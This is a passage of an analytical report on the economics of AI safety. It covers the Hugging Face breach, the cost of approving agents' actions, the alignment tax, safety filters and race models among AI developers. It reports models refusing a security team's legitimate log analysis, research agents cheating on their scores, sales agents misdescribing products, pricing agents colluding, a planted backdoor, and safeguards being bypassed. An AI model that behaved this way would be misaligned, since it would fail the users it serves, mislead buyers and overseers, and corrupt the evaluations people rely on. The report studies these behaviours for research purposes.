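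Hugging Face says its monitoring system detected the intrusion and that it used the Chinese model, GLM 5.2, for the later analysis. So the refusals delayed its work to find out which systems and passwords the attackers had reached, but didn't stop it from noticing the attack. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, instead reports that Hugging Face needed GLM 5.2 to detect the intrusion.

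Calling GLM 5.2 the less aligned model on this task would be misleading, because it did what a legitimate user asked and nobody was harmed. The models that refused failed their user without protecting anyone. The danger is that if GLM 5.2 will analyse attack code for a hospital's security team, it may also do so for a criminal.

Suppose 1,000 customers send a developer attack code, 995 of them defenders and 5 criminals. If the developer can't tell them apart, it can refuse everyone and disappoint the 995 honest customers, or help everyone and leave the criminals' victims to bear the harm. Helping everyone brings in more money. Refusing everyone also protects the victims less than it seems to, because the criminals can download an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. The developer would do better if it could verify its customers' identities and give defenders fuller access, though this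 would cost money and make some honest customers wait.

People quickly used the episode to argue for dropping safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, complaining that limiting American models on tasks Chinese models handle was "only making ourselves less competitive". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that attackers don't respect guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion because his company's business depends on open models. Perrigo reports that Nvidia also cited the incident when it and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to develop open AI tools for defence.

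Hugging Face was more careful, writing that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. The episode shows that leaving a careful developer over refusals can be easy, though a single emergency can't show how many customers do so. Forlini cites a report that GLM 5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the defenders gave up little capability by switching.

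Developers have to consider governments as well as customers when they decide what their models should refuse. In June 2026, after reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards on hacking, the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models. A developer whose models refuse too little can therefore lose access to a market, which hurts its business far more than frustrating a few security teams.

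### Letting agents work without approval

An agent that stops to ask permission is safer than one that doesn't, but a person has to take the time to answer it. A person who spent just 10 seconds on each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log would have needed about 47 hours, or nearly six working days, to read it once. The company wanted to match its attacker's speed, and it could not have done so if its analysis agents had waited for a person at every step.

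Reading a log is a fairly safe job to delegate because a mistake changes nothing outside the report, but agents that can act are more dangerous. Forlini puts the number of actions in the attack on Hugging Face at 17,600, and OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for several days. Approving each action at 10 seconds apiece would have taken about 49 hours, but someone could have stopped the attack. OpenAI saved that time, and the break-in harmed a different company.

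These figures come from one unusual incident, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users let agents work alone. The incentive to do so is easy to estimate, though. Suppose an office worker's agent asks for approval 60 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to deal with. The worker then spends half an hour a day on approvals. At $60 an hour, that costs the firm $7,500 over a year of 250 working days.

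Now suppose that 1 in a million of the agent's actions would cause a disaster that the worker would have prevented. At 15,000 actions a year, the chance of a disaster without approvals is about 1.5% a year. If a disaster would cost the firm $100,000 and outsiders $1 million, approvals save the firm an expected $1,500 a year, and the firm and outsiders combined $16,500. Turning approvals off therefore gains the firm an expected $6,000 a year, but society as a whole loses $9,000.

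The firm would keep the approvals if they were cheaper. For example, an agent that asked only before actions that are hard to undo might need 5 approvals a day instead of 60, at a cost of $625 a year. Even a firm that ignored outsiders would find this worth paying if the 5 requests included the dangerous ones. The worker may also read 5 requests more carefully than 60, because a person who has approved the last 59 without a problem is likely to approve the next one without looking.

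### Seeking profit through deception and collusion

A business agent told to make as much money as possible may find that some of the best opportunities are dishonest. For example, in El and Zou's sales experiment, models misdescribed products more often after being trained only to win customers. They think people may soon leave shopping to AI assistants, and sellers would then train their agents to persuade other AI models. A buyer's assistant might be easier to fool than a person if a seller can practise on the same model thousands of times. But the assistant could also check every claim against the manufacturer's specifications, which few human shoppers do.

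Pricing agents could harm customers without saying anything false. Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them $6. When they compete, both charge $7, 100 people buy the product, and each shop makes a $50 profit. If both charge $9, only 80 people buy it, but each shop makes a $120 profit. Those 80 buyers each pay $2 more, and the other 20 people no longer buy the product.

Normally this arrangement is hard to keep up, because a shop that cuts its price to $8 might attract 90 customers and make $180 while its rival sells nothing. But if the rival's pricing agent matches the cut within a minute, the two shops split the 90 customers and make $90 each, which is less than the $120 each made before. An agent that learns this will leave its price at $9, even if neither owner asks for collusion and the agents never exchange a message.

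This example shows how collusion could be profitable, but not how often AI agents would collude. El and Zou's results don't show that either, because their models competed over wording and never set a price. Whether collusion is profitable also depends on the market. With ten shops instead of two, one shop that keeps its price low can make collusion unprofitable for the other nine. A new shop can also always open and charge $7.

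### Which advantages last

Customers can end the advantage if they discover the harm, object to it and can buy elsewhere. A false claim about a watch case is easy to discover once the case arrives. Suppose the claim raises a shop's sales from 50 to 56 and each sale earns $5. The shop gains $30, but if each return costs it $10, three extra returns cancel the gain, and some of those customers won't come back. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. Their simulated customers never received a product, so the experiment measured the gains from dishonesty before anyone discovers it. Voters discover dishonesty less easily than shoppers do, and they can't quickly undo their choice.

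Flattery is harder for customers to notice because it feels like good advice. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom talked to an AI system every other day. Those with a sycophantic system felt increasingly understood by it, and they kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people with a neutral system did. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). The harm was too small for most people to notice, let alone trace to the AI system. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might change if people could see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. If so, a developer could win customers with honesty as well as reliability, but only once customers could see the flattery.

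A firm that stops supervising its agents may not discover the danger for years. At a 1.5% chance of disaster per year, it has an 86% chance of avoiding one for ten years. Over that time it saves $75,000, and its managers may conclude that the approvals were a waste of money. A competitor that kept them would have higher costs and no visible benefit.

Discovering an AI's misaligned behavior doesn't end the advantage when its user already knows and approves. A criminal who learns that a model will write attack code has a reason to use it. Shoppers may object strongly when they learn that two shops' pricing agents are keeping prices high, but if both shops charge $9, the shoppers have no cheaper one to go to.

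## Can safe AI win because it is the better product?

A less aligned system can win customers by flattering them or deceiving other people. But unreliable systems also lose customers, and governments may stop developers from selling dangerous ones. If those losses outweigh the gains, developers seeking profit will make AI safe, even if nobody involved worries about safety.

### Alignment as the limit on what developers can sell

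In 2023 the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that alignment could become the "binding constraint" on deploying very capable AI, meaning the last obstacle left after developers had overcome the others. He used covid to show how quickly a society can change its mind. Few people paid attention to it in February 2020, and a few weeks later the United States was in lockdown. He expected a similar reaction as AI approached human-level ability, when frightening demonstrations would lead the press, employees, company boards and governments to put pressure on developers. Under that pressure, he argued, a developer could not release a system that many serious experts thought had a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

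Aschenbrenner doubted that existing methods could reassure anyone, because they rely on people to judge what an AI system produces. Nobody can reliably check 100,000 lines of code that are too complicated to follow, so nobody can correct the faults in them. A developer that found a method without this weakness would have an advantage over its competitors. If one developer finishes a model in January but needs a year to convince regulators that it is safe, a rival that finishes in April and needs only three months can start selling in July, six months earlier. Even a developer that only wants to win should therefore invest in alignment, and Aschenbrenner thought this would be true even if there were only a 50% chance of the public blocking an unproven system.

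The argument is easiest to accept for ordinary harms. Few businesses could use a model throughout their work if it might break the law without warning. There is also some precedent for governments closing a market, such as the export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

But the argument works only if officials can tell good evidence of safety from bad. Aschenbrenner himself expected society's response to be intense and badly organised. A government might approve an unsafe system after a persuasive demonstration, or ban a safe one. Developers would also have to anticipate the pressure years in advance, because alignment research takes time. And a developer can benefit from a model it never sells, for example by using it to design the next one, so a ban on sales would not prevent an accident inside the company.

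### Customers who want what they asked for

A simpler version of the optimistic case doesn't require public alarm. Suppose two coding agents are equally fast, but one gets 95 of every 100 tasks right and the other gets 90. If each mistake costs $50 to repair, a firm with 400 tasks a month saves $1,000 a month with the more reliable agent, and should be willing to pay up to that much extra for it, even if nobody at the firm knows about AI alignment.

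Sceptics reply that customers seem to reward a company's safety work no more than its environmental record, which has a small effect on what people buy. They point out that hardly any customers seemed to care when OpenAI's safety team disappeared. One sceptic admits switching to newer models because they were more capable, even though they sometimes lied blatantly.

The comparison with environmental records is unfair in one respect, because a firm that buys a more aligned agent gets better work, while a shopper who buys from a greener company gets the same shirt. But the firm only benefits this way when the faults it avoids would have shown up in its own work. Customers can't tell a model that behaves badly only in rare situations from one that always behaves well, so for those faults the comparison is about right. Perhaps only a few hundred specialists could check a technical proof that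 a system is aligned, but customers could rely on a government institute to check it for them if they trusted the institute.

### How competition affects safety spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out what profit alone would lead companies to spend on safety. In this mathematical model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing deploying firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which costs the agency a fine or some of its reputation. The companies act in this order:

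1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, which makes the model safer for every agency.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The agencies compete by deciding how many holidays to sell.

An agency's cost per sale is a + b/N^β, where N is the amount of useful safety data. a is the cost that would remain with unlimited data, b is the cost that accidents add at the lowest level of training (N = 1), and β sets how quickly that added cost falls as N grows. Each extra batch of data lowers the cost by less than the one before.

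Suppose accidents cost an agency $100,000 divided by the number of batches of data, and each batch costs $1,000. The agency's total cost is lowest at 10 batches, when it pays $10,000 for accidents and $10,000 for data. If the developer has already supplied the equivalent of 4 batches, the agency adds 6, and if the developer has supplied 7, the agency adds 3. The total is 10 either way, so extra spending by the developer makes the chatbot safer only once it supplies more than the agency would have bought on its own.

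Competition gives each agency a further reason to spend on safety. Suppose a safer chatbot costs an agency $10,000 and saves it $6,000 in accidents. The agency would lose $4,000 on this alone, but lower costs also let it sell more holidays, taking customers worth $7,000 in profit from its rivals. The agency therefore gains $3,000, while the industry as a whole loses $4,000. Since every agency has this incentive, together they spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

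Competing firms can choose more safety than would maximise industry profit and still spend too little on it. Suppose five firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, accident costs halve when safety data doubles, and a developer contributes little. Tsoy's formulas then put the firms' level of safety 53% above the level that would maximise industry profit. If what consumers gain as buyers also counts, the best level is 58% above the profit-maximising one, so these firms spend slightly too little. More competitors can also reduce safety. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers the level of safety by 17%, because each firm sells less and so gains less from making each sale safer.

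The developer may spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose $6,000 of extra training would save ten agencies $1,000 each. If bargaining gives the developer half of the savings, it would receive $5,000 and lose $1,000 overall, so it skips the training. The agencies would be better off paying for it together, but each bargains alone, after the developer has decided what to spend.

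Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data reliably reduces. In the model, harm to a stranger matters only to the extent that it costs the deploying firm money. The model also assumes that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful, and nobody has yet tested its predictions against firms' actual spending. Still, it gives a good reason to expect travel chatbots to be reasonably careful even if the public never campaigns for it.

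### Is the alignment tax falling?

If safety makes a model less useful, developers have more reason to leave it out. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and only slightly reduces a model's general abilities. Its technique adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, which has only a marginal effect on those abilities.

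#### Lost capability

Researchers usually measure this part of the tax by giving a model the same tests before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the first score minus the second, so a fall from 80 to 77 is a tax of 3 points.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recounts early findings on how alignment training affects capability. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on people's judgements of its answers, and the model got worse at some standard language tests. Mixing in some of the original training greatly reduced the decline. Other researchers found that similar training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable, but raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters on some tests (an "alignment bonus").

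Later results still vary widely. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tested two small open-weight models with an alignment adjustment off and with it set to strength 2.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, off | Llama, strength 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, off | Qwen, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.78 | 60.01 | 71.39 | 69.31 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.01 | 54.74 | 82.22 | 65.50 |
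| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.29 | 61.07 | 56.37 | 61.05 |

Both models became more truthful. Llama lost almost no ability in the process, but Qwen lost a fifth of its mathematics score. A business that wanted help with accounts would probably choose the less truthful version of Qwen. But the same year, *QA-LIGN* (2025) reported that a different method of safety training raised a model's score on the same mathematics test by 4.09%, so developers can avoid the loss in at least some cases.

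Models that reason at length before they answer may be harder to align without reducing their abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the safety data that made a reasoning model safest also reduced its abilities the most. According to the survey, the best remedies still left a slight loss. As late as November 2026, *SAVeR$^2$* proposed a new way to avoid this loss.

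These results don't establish a trend, because the researchers used different models, methods and tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises. The evidence suggests that the loss can be close to zero, but a developer cannot count on that for a new kind of model.

Canale measured whether alignment takes more effort as models grow. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers barely changed with size. The effort needed to correct the risky attitudes models expressed grew as size to the power 0.48, so a model 100 times larger would need about 9 times the effort. If the total budget grew in proportion to size, the share needed for this correction would shrink. For sycophancy, the exponent was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain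 to tell whether the share would shrink. These are a single researcher's results on open-weight models, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

#### The cost of filters

The clearest fall in cost is for safety filters, separate programs that check a conversation for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported about 1% for a later version. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models, the added cost would fall from about $2.4 billion a year to about $100 million.

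Most of the reduction in computing came from checking in two stages. The first check uses little computing. It reads signals inside the model while the model writes an answer, and passes only suspicious conversations to a second check that uses much more. Suppose the first check uses 0.5% of the computing needed for an answer and the second uses 50%. If 1 conversation in 100 needs the second check, checking adds 1% on average. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the later version, reports a 40-fold reduction, but this is relative to a filter Anthropic tried between the two versions, which used more computing than the first. Relative to the first version, the reduction is about 24-fold.

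#### Harmless requests that a model refuses

The filters also became less annoying. The first version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, about 19 in a sample of 5,000. According to Anthropic, the later version refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use.

Models also refuse some harmless requests without any filter, and the rate of these refusals has not fallen steadily. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests and the older Opus 4 refused 0.05%, a difference small enough to be chance. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it also refused harmless ones more often. A month later, Anthropic described Opus 5 as having one of the lowest rates of wrongful refusal among recent models.

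A low average can hide a large loss of usefulness for a few people, such as the security team at Hugging Face. Speakers of some languages may also lose more than others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) proposes checking this by comparing how aligned and unaligned versions of a model answer harmless requests in the same language. This prevents a model's general weakness in, say, Swahili from being mistaken for an effect of alignment.

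### Letting AI do the alignment research

Part of the alignment tax is the work of finding alignment methods, and AI systems may be able to reduce that work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy and other faults with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

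Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the score, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The best methods worked for all ten faults, on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

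Twenty-eight human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of these faults. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%. The contest favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150 attempts.

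The difference in price is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. The same amount would pay a human researcher for less than a working day.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had tuned its data to this audit, which covered only the same ten faults, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's full training.

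The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and a few tried to disguise a method that broke the rules. None of the methods in the final results came from cheating, but the researchers warn that an agent more intent on a high score could be harder to catch. They also expect automated research to progress more slowly on faults that appear only after days of work, because each test takes so long. If capability research gets faster feedback, safety could fall behind even as it becomes cheaper.

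*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automating alignment research could leave a developer confident in a system that is still unaligned. Much of this research has no test with a clear right answer, so an automated program could produce convincing work with mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice.

### Faults that buyers never see

Buyers pay to get rid of faults they notice, and training works best on faults that researchers can test for. Canale demonstrated this with a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. When the training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. General safety training, done without knowledge of the trigger, failed to remove it in four of the five model sizes. Canale planted the backdoor deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show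 how often such faults arise by themselves.

A developer that responds only to its customers could therefore make models that seem better and better while their hidden faults increase. Suppose a model has 100 faults and testers can find 90. The developer fixes those, and the model passes every test with 10 faults left. If the next model has 200 faults and testers can find 170, fixing those leaves 30, but the model still passes every test and would look as flawless to customers as the first. Better tests would help, but a developer that passes the existing ones gains little from paying for harder ones.

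Rare disasters are a more serious problem for the optimistic case. A travel agency can count the complaints about bad advice and work out what they cost. It has no such record for an engineered epidemic that has never happened, and researchers have no examples to build a test from. Even if the agency had a reliable estimate of the risk, its choice of developer would barely change that risk.

A low price also makes it easier to add protections that mainly benefit people other than the customer. Anthropic designed its filters mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which protects the public far more than it protects the customer who pays for an answer. Customers might not pay 24% extra for that. If the filter adds only 1% to the price, a developer can afford to include it because its managers think it right or fear the blame, and most customers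 will hardly notice.

### How much protection a low price brings

When safety is less expensive, the main effect is that careful developers are more likely to build known methods into their models. Finding new methods also becomes less expensive, but mostly for faults that someone can already measure.

Whether users keep a safeguard on depends on how much it inconveniences them, which may be very different from what it costs the developer. A filter that works unnoticed will usually stay on. Frequent approval requests cost an agent's developer almost nothing, but they take up the user's time, so the user is likely to turn them off.

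Getting every other developer to adopt the method is the hardest part. A developer that leaves out a filter saves only 1% of its computing, but it also gains the customers whose requests the filter would have blocked. Developers may also use safer methods to go faster. The competitive advantage that the optimistic argument relies on also gives a method's inventor a reason to keep it secret. A developer that solved alignment and told nobody might win the market, but other developers would continue to release models without the solution.

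## Why would developers who fear the risk still race?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to ask why companies that would all rather slow down find it so difficult.

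In a race, arriving earlier brings a reward, so each competitor gains by spending less time on safety. Economists can use a mathematical model of a race to work out what puts a developer at a disadvantage when it slows down, and how much it would help if only one developer did so. Nobody can predict from such a model what Google or Anthropic will do.

### Racing to be first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's skill, and the team then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

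A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and neither knows its own or its rival's skill. Skill can add up to 1 to a team's score, the same as dropping all precautions. Both teams start with a safety level of 0.8. A team that lowers this to 0.79 wins 1 percentage point more often, and each extra win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now 1 percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal and the chance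 of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both were completely safe.

The table below gives the chance of disaster in other cases, worked out from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with the same range of skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill is known | Each team knows its own skill | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
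| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams make this race more dangerous because a team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it risks less by cutting its precautions. Knowing how the teams compare also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

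Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. If skill matters four times as much, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Governments may be more hostile to each other than companies are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who consider falling behind a rival country unacceptable could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, sums up the usual argument for racing as "if we don't build it, then they will".

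In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing isn't in anyone's interest, even a government's. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They doubt that the first country to build it would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. They also argue that a race would increase the risk of catastrophe, including through nuclear instability, and that cooperation could prevent a rival from becoming dominant at much less risk. If they are right, governments overestimate how much they would lose by coming second, and correcting this mistake would make the race safer.

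### What a month's delay costs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much faster three developers would go through a "takeoff period" if they raced than if a common rule limited them all. The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of the three developers decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. If any developer loses control of its AI, the catastrophe destroys all three. If they all survive, they compete for a prize, such as commercial leadership, and a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win. Slowing down usually reduces the danger because the developer has done more safety research by the time it reaches each new level of capability.

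Gan measures danger by adding up the hazard over the whole period. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a total hazard of about 1.39 means a 75% chance. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by all three developers would reduce the hazard by at least Nr + κ(N−1)π.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
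| r | Share of its payoff a developer loses by receiving it a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | How much the contest rewards speed (each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, or about 1.08) | 0.075 |
| π | The prize as a share of the industry's total value | 0.5 |

Suppose each developer is worth $100 billion without the prize, and the prize is worth $300 billion. A developer level with its two rivals has a one in three chance of winning, so it expects $200 billion on average. Delaying by a month lowers its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which costs it $5 billion. Waiting a month for its money costs another $0.5 billion. The total is $5.5 billion, or 2.75% of what it expects to receive, so the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the hazard by at least 2.75%.

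However, a delay by one developer removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove, so the industry-wide reduction has to be three times as large, or 8.25% a month. The formula gives the same total, since Nr is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% and κ(N−1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%.

Under a common rule, all three developers delay together, so nobody's chance of the prize changes and each benefits from the full reduction in risk. They lose only the 0.25% from waiting a month. If the chance of catastrophe were 75%, developers under a common rule would accept a month's delay that lowered it to just under 74.94%. Racing developers would accept the delay only if it lowered the chance to about 73%.

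This difference has a large effect on how fast the developers go:

| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

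The racing developers all know about the 75% risk, and a catastrophe would destroy them too. They continue because a developer that slowed down alone would lose part of the prize, and most of the danger would remain.

### One developer's restraint or a common rule

If one developer cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Most of this reduction comes from the careful developer's own restraint, because Gan attributes a third of the industry's hazard to each developer. If the rivals did not slow down at all, the probability would still fall to about 61%. A milder cut to 10% lowers the probability to 68% if one developer makes it, and to 52% if all three do.

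When one developer slows down, its rivals may even speed up. With three developers, if one slows down slightly, the other two speed up if the prize is less than three times what each company is otherwise worth, and slow down if it is more.

A voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't last in Gan's model. Once all three developers had slowed to the pace of the common rule, each could improve its chance of the prize by speeding up again, while bearing only a third of the added hazard. A voluntary agreement that doesn't cover speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

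Developers would also slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's research would make everyone's models more dangerous, including its own. In practice, developers publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign competitors can read what they do publish. Gan's calculation covers catastrophe from losing control of AI, but not harm from people who misuse the published findings.

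#### How far to trust the numbers

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan takes the three companies, the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their computing on capability research, and chooses the value of κ that produces this share. The result therefore shows how large the rewards for winning would have to be to cause such a race, not whether they are that large.

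The argument also assumes that delay helps. If developers learned nothing from safety research, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. But Gan's common rule serves only the developers and ignores the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone else, who might want an even slower takeoff.

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% risk at full speed. A common rule lowers this risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the first calculation. A racing developer now accepts a month's delay if it would reduce the hazard by at least 1.7%, which is still 6.9 times the reduction required under the common rule.

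The relative importance of the race's two causes also changes with the full-speed risk. These causes are competition for the prize and the externality, which is the harm a developer's speed does to its rivals. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk when the full-speed risk is 75%, but for 44% when it is 25%. Gan averages these figures over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, because the order affects the result.

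Gan's version of the race does not hold if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because developers would then spend more than 50% on capability research even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. These estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier, but if the full-speed risk were also that low, Gan's figures for the race would not apply.

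### More competitors

In Gan's model, each additional developer gives the others another rival whose prize they can take. Two racing developers use 11% of their computing for capability research and face a 53% risk of catastrophe. With three developers, the risk is 75%. Four or five developers use 95% of their computing for capability research, the most they can, and face an 81% risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model, in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects building AGI to harm the company more than help it.

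Racing can be rational even for a company that fears the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would be worth −100 to every company, building AGI first without a catastrophe would be worth 60 to the company that did it, and the chance of catastrophe is 50% whoever wins. Winning is then worth half of 60 minus half of 100, or −20. Losing to a rival is worth −50, because the company faces the same chance of catastrophe without any chance of profit. Every company would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the one to build it.

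In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that companies may as well take part and hope to win, since a catastrophe would affect them even if they stayed out. This could help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support regulation out of self-interest, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

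These researchers are more hopeful than Gan about what a single careful company can achieve. They find that if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and sometimes all of them benefit. The promise must be hard to break, because rivals would have no reason to respond to one the company could quietly abandon.

They also find that limiting computing power can make AI less safe. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make AI safer because each company can spend more on both safety and speed, but when there are many, extra resources increase the risk. A government that restricted computing power without reducing the number of companies would need to know which situation it was in.

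*Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. In its model, the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of risk-taking can last. The effect of a third or fourth developer therefore depends on details that nobody has measured, such as whether new companies bring their own computing power or take it from the others. The argument that competition creates a danger a single developer would not face is better supported than any claim about the ideal number of developers.

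### When fear of disaster stops the race

A high enough risk can stop some races without any rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Knowledge about safety advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. There is no danger until the more advanced company gets ahead of this knowledge. It then risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

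The companies' choices depend on how the risk of racing compares with two cutoffs, (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Risk of racing | What can last when the companies start level with safety |
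|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 1 | Keeping pace with safety, but not permanent racing |

Suppose the risk is 0.9. If two evenly matched companies both keep pace with safety, each earns 0.40 (in units based on its starting profit). If both race, each earns about 0.345, so each would prefer that both go slowly. But if a company with a slight lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 0.340, a little less than if it had raced too.

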